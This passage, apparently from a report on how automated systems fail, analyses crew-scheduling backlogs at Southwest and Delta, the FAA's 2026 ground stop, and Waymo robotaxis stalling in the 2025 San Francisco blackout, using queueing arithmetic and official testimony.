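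A market-wide kill switch would cause the same problems as a single firm's, on a larger scale. Every firm with open positions would be unable to close them. If the switch stopped only AI agents, regulators would first have to identify which orders came from them. If agents supplied much of the market's liquidity, stopping them could also remove many of the remaining buyers from a falling market.

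A firm would face the rollback problem again when it restarted trading. If it no longer trusts its trading model, it might return to last year's version, but other firms may have changed how they trade since then. The firm could reduce this risk by running the old model on current market data without letting it send orders, then reconnecting it with a low exposure limit.

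## Airline crew scheduling after mass disruption

An airline can stop flying within minutes but take days to restart, because its crews and aircraft are scattered and its records may no longer show where they are. In December 2022, Southwest Airlines lost track of many of its crews after a winter storm. Fortune (2023) reported that Southwest took eight days to recover, while other major airlines were running again almost as soon as the storm passed. Southwest's crew software was a conventional optimiser rather than a learned model, and it searched for good schedules under rules that people wrote.

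### How software assigns crews

Airlines build crew schedules out of pairings. A pairing is a series of flights, often spread over several days, that starts and ends at the crew's home base and respects the limits on working hours and rest. The software generates many possible pairings and chooses the cheapest set that covers every flight:

$$\min \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j = 1 \ \text{ for every flight } i$$

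Here $c_j$ is the cost of pairing j, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if pairing j includes flight i and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is 1 if the airline uses pairing j and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an airline has to fly from Denver to Chicago and back, then from Denver to Phoenix and back. One crew could fly all four flights in a 12-hour day for $5,000, or two crews could split the round trips for $3,000 each. The software chooses the single crew. If snow delayed the first departure by two hours, that crew's day would last 14 hours and exceed a 13-hour limit, so the software would have to switch to two crews.

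To find a second crew, the software needs data on who is in Denver, how long they have been on duty and when they last rested. Engineers call this information the state of the system. If the recorded state is wrong, the software can return a schedule that is legal and cheap but impossible to fly, because it assigns a Denver flight to a pilot resting in Baltimore.

A small share of wrong crew records can affect a much larger share of flights. If each flight needs two pilots and three flight attendants, and 5% of records are wrong, 23% of crews will include at least one person who can't be there. If 20% of records are wrong, 67% will. These figures hold only if errors are independent. In practice, errors tend to affect whole crews together, so fewer flights would be affected, but each would be missing more people.

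### Southwest loses its crews

Andrew Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, gave the company's account to a Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). The storm was worse than forecast. Southwest cancelled almost all its Denver flights from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December, and almost all its Chicago Midway flights from midday on 22 December to the end of 23 December. Denver and Midway were its two largest stations and the home bases of a quarter of its flight crews.

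Crews generally worked three-day pairings, so a crew that could not leave Denver on the first day also missed its flights on the second and third. Schedulers filled the gaps with reserve crews from other bases. But as the storm moved east, Southwest began cancelling flights shortly before departure instead of in batches well ahead, and each late cancellation undid plans the schedulers had just made. They fell behind in recording the changes. Watterson said the crew software never stopped working, but without updated records it could not reassign crews to the uncovered flights.

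Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, described the same days to the committee from the crews' side. Southwest used two separate optimisers. The first, nicknamed the Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. SkySolver then rearranged crews, and its changes could conflict with the Baker's. By 24 December, crew schedulers had told the dispatchers that they could not handle any more inquiries. The scheduling systems had assigned some people wrongly and lost others, so schedulers had to track crews by hand. Crews who phoned in to report their location spent hours on hold, if they got through at all.

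Southwest had plenty of pilots, but Murray counted between 1,000 and 2,500 a day travelling as passengers to reach their next assignment. One pilot spent five days at work without flying an aircraft, and his last assignment left him in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from his base.

### Why the backlog kept growing

A backlog of crew changes can keep growing after the storm that caused it has ended. Suppose schedulers can process 300 changes an hour and ordinary disruption brings in 200. They have 100 an hour to spare for the backlog. But changes that wait also create work, because crews miss flights that then need new crews. If every 100 waiting changes generate five more each hour, a backlog of B changes grows or shrinks at the rate

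$$\frac{dB}{dt} = 200 + 0.05B - 300$$

The backlog shrinks when fewer than 2,000 crew schedule changes are waiting, but above that it grows at an increasing rate, which Woods calls decompensation. With 3,000 waiting, the schedulers fall behind by another 50 changes in the next hour, even in perfect weather.

Cancelling two-thirds of all flights would cut incoming changes from 200 an hour to about 67. The schedulers would then clear the same backlog of 3,000 in about 21 hours. These numbers are invented and leave out the changes that the mass cancellation itself would create, but the tipping point exists whenever delayed work creates more work.

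### The deliberate cut

On 26 December Southwest decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. This cut daily departures from a holiday peak of about 4,000 to about 1,500, according to the final summary of the airline's review (Southwest Airlines, 2023). Staff used the time to move crews and aircraft into position for the full schedule, which the airline resumed on 30 December with few problems.

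The pilots' union agreed that Southwest had to do something drastic but criticised how it chose which flights to cancel. Murray said that managers cancelled any flight that appeared to have no crew, although very few of the cancelled flights lacked a captain and first officer. Each unnecessary cancellation stranded another crew. Southwest also operated 517 flights without passengers to reposition aircraft and crews, many on routes where it had cancelled the passenger flights.

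Southwest cancelled more than 16,700 flights in the last 11 days of December, equal to about four days of its normal service. The three days of reduced flying account for roughly 7,500 of them. The backlog arithmetic supports the view that an earlier cut would have meant fewer cancellations, because a smaller backlog needs a shorter pause. This is easier to argue in hindsight, however, since on 23 December managers would have had to cancel thousands of Christmas flights that they still hoped to operate.

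### The company's explanation and the union's

Both sides agreed that late cancellations had overwhelmed the schedulers, but they disagreed about the cause. Watterson blamed poor preparation for winter weather, including too little de-icing equipment, and said the storm had become a crew-scheduling problem by 24 December. Murray blamed outdated procedures and years of underinvestment in crew software. He said other airlines had used the same crew optimiser during the same storm without trouble.

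The best evidence for the union is Southwest's earlier failure in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida left the airline unable to manage its crews and it cancelled over 2,200 flights at a cost of $75 million. More de-icing equipment would not have helped. Watterson himself had told staff on 26 December that Southwest had aircraft available but its technology could not match crews to them. At the hearing, he acknowledged a "particular fault" in the crew software and said a fix would go live the next day, but he still called winter operations the root cause (Senate Commerce Committee transcript, 2023).

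Ice and wind probably explain the first three days of the disruption, and the failure of crew scheduling explains why it lasted so long afterwards. Both witnesses had interests to protect, since the union negotiates pilots' contracts with Southwest and the company was defending its management before Congress.

It is also hard to call the failure wholly unanticipated. The union said it had warned about crew scheduling since 2014, and Airline Weekly reports that Watterson confirmed the company knew of these concerns. In November 2022, Murray had said publicly that Southwest was "one thunderstorm, one air traffic control event, one IT router failure away" from a meltdown. The airline had no plan for losing its crew records, either in a normal working week or at Christmas.

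### Costs and penalty

The disruption cost Southwest about $800 million before tax in the last quarter of 2022, according to the airline's *4th Quarter 2022 Financial Results*. It cost roughly another $380 million in the following quarter, mostly because of cancelled return trips and slower bookings (Southwest Airlines, 2023).

The government penalized Southwest for how it treated its customers. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted more than 16,900 cancelled or significantly delayed flights and over two million affected passengers in *Order 2023-12-11* (2023). It found that Southwest had failed to provide adequate phone support, to promptly notify over a million people of cancellations, and to give thousands prompt or proper refunds. The department made no finding about the crew software and closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without reaching a decision.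 Southwest denied breaking the law but agreed to settle.

Southwest's penalty was $140 million, but only $35 million of it was payable to the Treasury. The airline received credit for the rest, $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given to passengers and $72 million for vouchers it would give to future passengers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the final $11 million of the Treasury payment in return for Southwest's spending on its operations centre, so the airline paid the Treasury $24 million. The cancellations themselves cost Southwest far more and were presumably the stronger reason to change.

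### Delta's backlog after CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines had a similar problem without a storm after a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled Windows computers at many airlines, including Delta, on 19 July 2024. Cliffipedia's *2024 Delta Air Lines disruption*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, cites Delta's chief information officer as saying that a crew-tracking program was running again by about 11 a.m. that day. But the program had a backlog of updates and spent the following days processing them.

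Fortune (2024) also reported that the tool could not process the number of changes. On Monday 22 July, most other airlines were nearly back to normal, but Delta cancelled around a fifth of its flights and had trouble locating its crews, according to Skift's *Delta’s Meltdown Enters Day 4 After IT Outage*. Webster (2024) writes that Delta fully returned to normal on Thursday 25 July, six days after the update. Flying's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million* reports that Delta put the cost at $500 million.

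A monitor that checked only whether the crew-tracking program was running would have reported a recovery on the first morning. A better monitor would have tracked the age of the oldest unprocessed update, or the share of crew members whose recorded location someone had confirmed that day.

Passengers also had few other flights to take. Delta's chief executive said the airline's flights that weekend were more than 90% booked. If every aircraft is 90% full, rebooking the passengers from one cancelled flight takes all the empty seats on nine later flights.

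### Rebuilding the record

Staff can rebuild a lost crew record by replaying every missed change in order, or by asking where everybody is now and starting from the answers. Replaying preserves the history an airline needs to calculate duty hours and pay, but it wastes effort on assignments that have since changed. If a pilot's assignment changed five times while the computer was down, staff would have to enter five updates, four of them already out of date.

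After a mass disruption, asking crews where they are is quick only if they have a quick way to answer. The Southwest pilots' union represents more than 10,200 pilots. If each phone call takes a scheduler five minutes, calling them all would take 850 hours of work. A hundred schedulers could finish in eight and a half hours, but by then many of the pilots they called first would have moved. An airline could collect most of the answers in minutes by sending each pilot a phone message with a button to confirm their location.

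Either method works better if the airline stops changing the schedule while it rebuilds the record. Southwest came close to this when it cut its schedule from 4,000 flights a day to 1,500. Fewer crew members moved, so schedulers could confirm a person's location before it became out of date. Southwest's chief executive said that the crew software was trying to solve problems that had already happened, such as finding a crew for a flight whose departure time had passed. An optimiser that treats such a flight as still open wastes computing time on it, so staff have to remove expired flights before they run it.

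### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide after its telecommunications network became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Airlines had to recover from a failure outside their own systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the halt lasted from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

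The FAA stopped traffic before it understood the fault. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that officials knew only that the network was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed. By contrast, Knight Capital's staff had left their router connected while they looked for the cause. The FAA was right to accept large and certain disruption to avoid a danger it could not yet measure.

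Although departures resumed the same evening, schedules took days to recover. Suppose a pilot starts work at noon and is due to make the last landing at 9 p.m. A delay of 4 hours 45 minutes moves that landing to 1:45 a.m., which breaks a 13-hour duty limit. The airline has to find another pilot or cancel the last flight, which leaves the aircraft in the wrong city the next morning. Travel Noire (2026) reports that airlines cancelled over 18,000 flights in three days and spent the weekend repositioning crews and aircraft.

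The FAA recorded about 12,462 cancellations on the first day, while the tracking site FlightAware counted 9,132. Some of the cancelled flights would not have operated anyway, so neither number measures the effect of the ground stop alone.

### How the official explanation changed

Officials and the contractor, L3Harris, revised their account several times in less than three weeks.

| Date | Source | Explanation |
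|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | Trouble during L3Harris's work on old lines, caused by either an installer's mistake or a faulty router |
| 15 November | FAA | About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overloaded older equipment, possibly from sites in Texas and Arkansas |
| 17 November | Duffy | No clarity yet about the root cause |
| 30 November | L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible |
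| 1 December | FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford | A technician forced through a router installation on a faulty fibre line |

Bedford's testimony to Congress on 1 December is the most detailed account so far. As Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports it, a technician tried and failed to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line stopped the router from configuring itself properly. When he forced the installation through, a backup copper line that should have contained the fault instead carried a flood of signals into the rest of the network.

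This account and the contractor's could both be true, since a line fault may have triggered the flood and incompatible routers may have sustained it. But the two causes would need different remedies, and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the FAA's analysis as preliminary. L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software, but the manufacturer said it had received no such request. On 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation and accused L3Harris of withholding network logs, which the company denied.

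Texas Public Radio's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026) reports Bedford's statement on 14 November that there was no evidence of any AI-related issue, but quotes no log or test to support it. Duffy also said that SMART, the FAA's new AI tool for managing air traffic, had played no role. These denials were weak evidence at the time because the officials did not yet know the cause. The December testimony is better evidence because it describes a chain of events that did not involve AI.

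Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI played a less direct role. In the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'*, he argues that AI now finds software vulnerabilities so quickly that organisations have to rush out patches, which strains old systems. That may apply to some of the other outages that week, but it fits the ground stop poorly because the router was part of a planned upgrade that the contractor had first attempted in October.

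### What people can take over

Controllers and pilots coped well on 13 November partly because they were doing their usual jobs with fewer working tools. Their workload also fell with every landing, because nobody else was taking off. Southwest's schedulers, by contrast, had to do by hand what software normally did, and their workload increased by the hour.

The most obvious limit on human fallback is scale. Optimisers let an airline run a schedule that no team could produce by hand, so staff cannot take over at full volume. An airline should know how many flights its staff can schedule manually and be ready to cut to that number. A backlog can build up in any service that sends its exceptions to a small human team, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis during the 2025 San Francisco blackout.

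People also need information that the failed system may have held. Even an experienced scheduler can't assign a pilot without knowing where the pilot is. A simple safeguard is to save a readable list of crew locations and duty hours every few minutes, somewhere that doesn't depend on the scheduling system. The list would soon be out of date, but schedulers could correct it instead of starting from nothing.

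Lost practice is harder to notice beforehand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who must take over when something unusual happens. But people lose skills they do not use, and someone who has only watched a process has little recent knowledge of how it responds. She argued that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

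For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Schedulers who lose their software face a similar task, since they must keep track of the whole network in their heads.

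More recent evidence from medicine concerns AI directly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of it.

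People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a person needs when the software fails.

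None of these studies tested crew schedulers, and accounts of Southwest's failure point to scale and missing information more than to lost skill. Skill loss would matter more at an airline that had automated its recovery decisions for years. The remedy is realistic practice. Murray asked for full-scale simulations involving frontline staff. An exercise in which schedulers lose the crew record halfway through would test all three limits.

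### Changes at Southwest and AI in 2026

Southwest's software supplier responded to the backlog by writing an upgrade to repair large numbers of broken pairings, which it also offered to other airlines. Southwest trained extra staff to help schedulers during extreme weather, improved electronic messages to crews, and put the people who plan the network under the same senior leader as those who run it each day. It also upgraded its existing dashboard of warning signs, such as impending late cancellations, and set more objective criteria for escalation. The dashboard and criteria are the most useful of these changes for an unanticipated failure, because a rising number of late cancellations is a warning whatever the cause.

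The Transportation Department credited such investments, including $112.4 million on the operations centre, with improving Southwest's results. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest rose from sixth for punctuality and eighth for completed flights in 2022 to third for both in the first nine months of 2025. The comparison favours Southwest because the 2022 figures include the December failure and the 2025 figures end before the Christmas peak. Good performance on ordinary days is also weak evidence of how an airline would handle a mass disruption, since Southwest had completed 99.1% of its flights in the months before the storm.

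The new tools that Southwest and the Department describe are still optimisers. AI has a more visible role in managing the airspace, where the FAA has begun to roll out SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace Routes and Trajectories). At the hearing on the ground stop, Representative Hank Johnson urged the FAA to test whether the new technology works as intended.

A learned model could help by predicting which flights will run late, so that the optimiser leaves more time between them. Such a model would have learned mostly from ordinary days and might be badly wrong in a storm like the one in 2022. It could also estimate where a missing crew is, so that schedulers know whom to call first. But before the airline assigns a pilot to a flight, somebody has to confirm that the pilot is there, rested and within the legal limit on working hours.

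## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis request confirmation from staff when the software has low confidence in a judgement. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and the cars sent more requests than staff could answer promptly. Cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and some blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

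Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, uses learned models in its driving software. But Philip Koopman, the engineer who helped define safety performance indicators, told Fortune (2025) that the software in the cars did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure".

### From the substation fire to the suspension

The blackout followed a fire at a substation and cut power to about 130,000 customers at its peak, according to the utility PG&E, cited in Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

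*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency, fire and police departments, gives the city's account. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The outage begins |
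| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers start phoning its hotline for first responders |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
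| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher phones about a Waymo blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about stopped cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive texts that all the reported locations are clear |

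Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. One blocked street at 2:20 doesn't disprove that, but the city's calls to the hotline were warnings, and they began about two hours before the surge in requests. Dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call.

The hotline had already failed during another emergency, on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Like Knight Capital after its test-data accident of 2011, Waymo had seen a smaller version of the problem but had not fixed it adequately.

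Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not clear the streets, just as disconnecting Knight's router would still have left the firm holding unwanted shares. Waymo's incident-response manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Waymo resumed service the day after the suspension, except in areas that still had no power.

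The lost-service measure would have been nearly useless to Waymo in the critical hour, because the people who suffered most were not its customers. Until 5:55 p.m. most customers could presumably still get a ride, so Q would have stayed fairly high while the ambulance was stuck.

### Counting the stopped cars

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. It does not give the number of cars that stopped. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative declined to give that number at a state conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets.

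Three weeks after the blackout, Waymo reported that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, counted under a state definition that covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to collect the cars in the rest. SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63. Its summary also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, of which there were about two for each of the 829 cars.

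Neither of Waymo's figures is a good measure of the harm. A system that handles 95% of dark signals without trouble would still fail 350 times at 7,000 signals. The 1,593 stops include some that ordinary traffic caused, and Waymo gave no figure for a normal Saturday.

The city's count was smaller, at 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked city buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city considers its count too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while city records contain at least four.

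The most useful missing figure is how long the stops lasted. A car that blocked a quiet street for two minutes would count as one stop, as would one that blocked an ambulance for half an hour. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo's explanation of the cause is fairly well supported, since the long waits on the hotline suggest that its staff were overloaded. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported at the time that several experts suspected the blackout had knocked out mobile phone service and cut the cars off from remote staff. Poor reception could have made some delays worse.

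### Safeguards designed for one car

A Waymo treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. It stops, gives way to cars that arrived earlier, and then crosses. If the software cannot determine whether to go, the car sends a request to a remote assistant and waits in place for an answer.

The assistants do not steer the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they respond to specific requests and that the driving software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

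This arrangement is sensible for a single car, because a wrong guess at an intersection could kill someone and a short wait does very little harm. It can also work for a large fleet if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 800 cars needs an assistant 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average eight cars need help at once, and the chance that more than 20 need it is less than one in 10,000, so 20 assistants would seem to be enough. In a blackout the requests are no longer independent, because hundreds of cars meet dark signals in the same hour.

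Four-way stops also work less well as traffic increases. They let fewer cars through than a working signal, and a cautiously driven car gets few chances to cross a crowded junction where other drivers don't take turns.

Waiting in place has the same weakness, because other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but several at the same junction block the road. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes six Waymos blocking an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square.

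### A queue with invented numbers

Suppose 800 cars are on the road and the staff can answer 800 requests an hour. As long as fewer than 800 arrive, any backlog soon clears. In a blackout, 1,000 arrive. The queue then grows by 200 an hour, so after one hour 200 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait 200/800 of an hour, or 15 minutes. After two hours, 400 cars are waiting and a new request will wait half an hour. If requests arrive at a rate λ and staff answer them at a lower rate μ, the wait for a new request after t hours is

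$$\text{wait} = \frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

A modest increase in requests can turn short waits into long ones. This may be why Waymo's cars suddenly ran into trouble after coping with the blackout for several hours.

The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but they would slow as the queue grows, because a waiting car doesn't reach new dark signals. If each moving car sends 1.25 requests an hour, the queue levels off with 160 cars, a fifth of the fleet, stopped in the road. The other 640 then send 800 requests an hour, which is as many as staff can answer.

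Even this limit can disappear, because a stopped car may trap the Waymo behind it, which then needs help too. If each waiting car causes more than 1.25 extra requests an hour, the queue keeps growing until most of the fleet is stuck. The same feedback made Southwest's backlog of crew changes grow after the storm had passed.

The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. If five Waymos are stuck in a line, advice to the fourth achieves nothing until the first has moved, and software that handles each car separately cannot determine which one to free first. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would have. Photographs from that evening did show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.

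Waymo could have shrunk the queue by having each car send fewer requests or by taking cars off the road. In the simple example, 200 cars are waiting after an hour. If Waymo then tells every car about the blackout and requests fall from 1,000 an hour to 600, the staff clear the backlog in an hour. If Waymo instead parks half the fleet and requests fall to 500 an hour, the staff clear it in 40 minutes. If Waymo parks half the fleet after only 15 minutes, when 50 cars are waiting, they clear it in ten minutes.

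Where the cars park also affects how many requests they send to staff. If 400 cars drive back to a depot, each crosses ten dark signals on the way, and one crossing in ten leads to a request, the journeys create another 400 requests, which is half an hour's work for the entire staff. Parking at the nearest safe kerb avoids most of these requests. On 20 December, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves. This was the right approach, but Waymo took it late.

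### Where a car should stop

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, an industry standard that sorts driving automation into levels. A level 4 system must reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over.

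Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not. On that view, a Waymo waiting in the middle of a dark intersection still needed a person to deal with the problem.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, describes cars that pull off the road when they can't reach remote staff in time. It presents this mainly as a response to a bad connection. In the blackout, a car could have had a good connection while all the remote staff were busy. A time limit would cover both cases. For example, a car that had waited two minutes for an answer could turn right and park. This would work only if the car waited before the intersection, because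 a car in the middle of a traffic jam has no room to pull over.

Waymo could also move stopped cars remotely. The company says in Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that some of its American staff could prompt a car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. But it had never used this capability outside training.

However, pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping in place. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations.

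The Cruise car would have been safest staying exactly where it was, whereas a Waymo in front of an ambulance needed to move. If engineers respond to the blackout by making cars clear the road faster, they make an accident like Cruise's more likely unless the car first checks that nobody is under or beside it. By default, a car should stay still after a collision until a person has checked, but get out of the way if it is at a dark traffic light with nothing touching it.

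### An argument that the fleet outgrew

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. It said that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now changing them to suit a larger fleet. The failure came from the combination of hundreds of dark signals and a limited staff. In its accounts of the blackout, Waymo doesn't say whether its safety case covered that combination.

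The assumption that remote staff would answer promptly was based on evidence from a smaller fleet, which shows why Barrett and colleagues want a wider deployment to trigger a re-evaluation. Koopman (2026) makes the related point in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the robotaxi and its remote assistant need to be acceptably safe together, which testing the car alone cannot establish.

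Monitoring how quickly staff answered requests might not have warned Waymo until shortly before 5 p.m., because with a large staff, average waits can stay short until nearly everyone is busy. Waymo would have learned more by measuring spare capacity directly, for instance by sending its staff a surge of simulated requests on a quiet night.

Critics have a strong case that Waymo should have done this. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time". Smith and another legal scholar, Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that allowed for remote assistants being overwhelmed. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, when connections, streets and staff could all become unavailable on the same day.

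Waymo's defenders also make reasonable points. Much of the gridlock would have happened without Waymo, since traffic lights were out on main roads and the city was telling residents to stay home. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said the cars could have resolved the jams if Waymo had let them cross without the extra check. A Waymo representative told the March hearing that, compared with human drivers, its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

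That figure comes from the company, and even if it is right, it doesn't measure how many cars might stop at once. If 800 taxis with separate drivers each break down one day in 1,000, at random, the city has to clear less than one a day on average. A driverless fleet that runs perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when all 800 cars stop at once, has the same average, but no city keeps enough tow trucks to clear 800 cars at once.

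### Software and emergency changes

By the end of January 2026, Waymo said it had an internal alert for sudden increases in remote assistance requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. The cars would then have more information and send fewer requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo product director as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

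SFCTA lists more training for hotline dispatchers and a triage system among the other changes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the Waymo manager who told the hearing "absolutely we did not perform well" also promised a communication line that would always be open during large events. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, compared the roughly 50-minute hold with the 30 seconds he said state law requires.

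The alert is a good idea but too narrow. Waymo describes it as responding to requests about dark signals, so it might miss a surge caused by floods or closed roads. As with Delta's crew updates, an alarm based on the age of the oldest unanswered request would work whatever the cause.

Marking a blackout region should shorten the queue considerably, but it removes a safety check by remote staff. The check was presumably meant to catch the rare case in which the software misjudged an intersection, and nobody will now catch that mistake during a blackout. It is unclear how much protection this loses, because remote staff make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Staff rushing through a long queue would probably make more such errors.

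Waymo's filing and the reports of the hearing describe the changes but contain no test results. According to SFCTA, company representatives declined to say when Waymo would have enough capacity to respond faster.

San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises to test them. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of the service in August. Commission staff had asked Waymo for its procedures during operational disruptions and received them in May. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys, citing the blackout as an example. The staff rejected the protest as outside the scope of their review, and said whether the cars operate safely on public roads is a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

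### Other fleet-wide failures in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation. According to The Next Web (2026), the cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

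The Wuhan cars stopped at almost the same time, whereas the problems in San Francisco built up over several hours. The timing in Wuhan suggests a fault in something the cars shared rather than overloaded staff, but the early reports don't establish this. A car that needs a central system to keep moving should still be able to leave a fast lane when that system fails.

Cars can also fail together because they run the same software. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after several failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways on 11 November, after three more entered a construction zone. The state noted that these incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. That is a reason to wait for evidence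 before accepting that the blackout fixes work.

Waymo can update every car to recognise a closed ramp, whereas one human driver's learning to do so doesn't teach the others. Software can spread a bad correction as quickly as a good one, and the construction-zone failures show that a fleet-wide update can leave part of the problem unsolved.

Later emergencies in San Francisco give mixed evidence about Waymo's preparation. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes robotaxis caught in holiday traffic, and this time the failure involved their batteries. If a jam lasts long enough, a waiting car can run out of charge and need to be towed.

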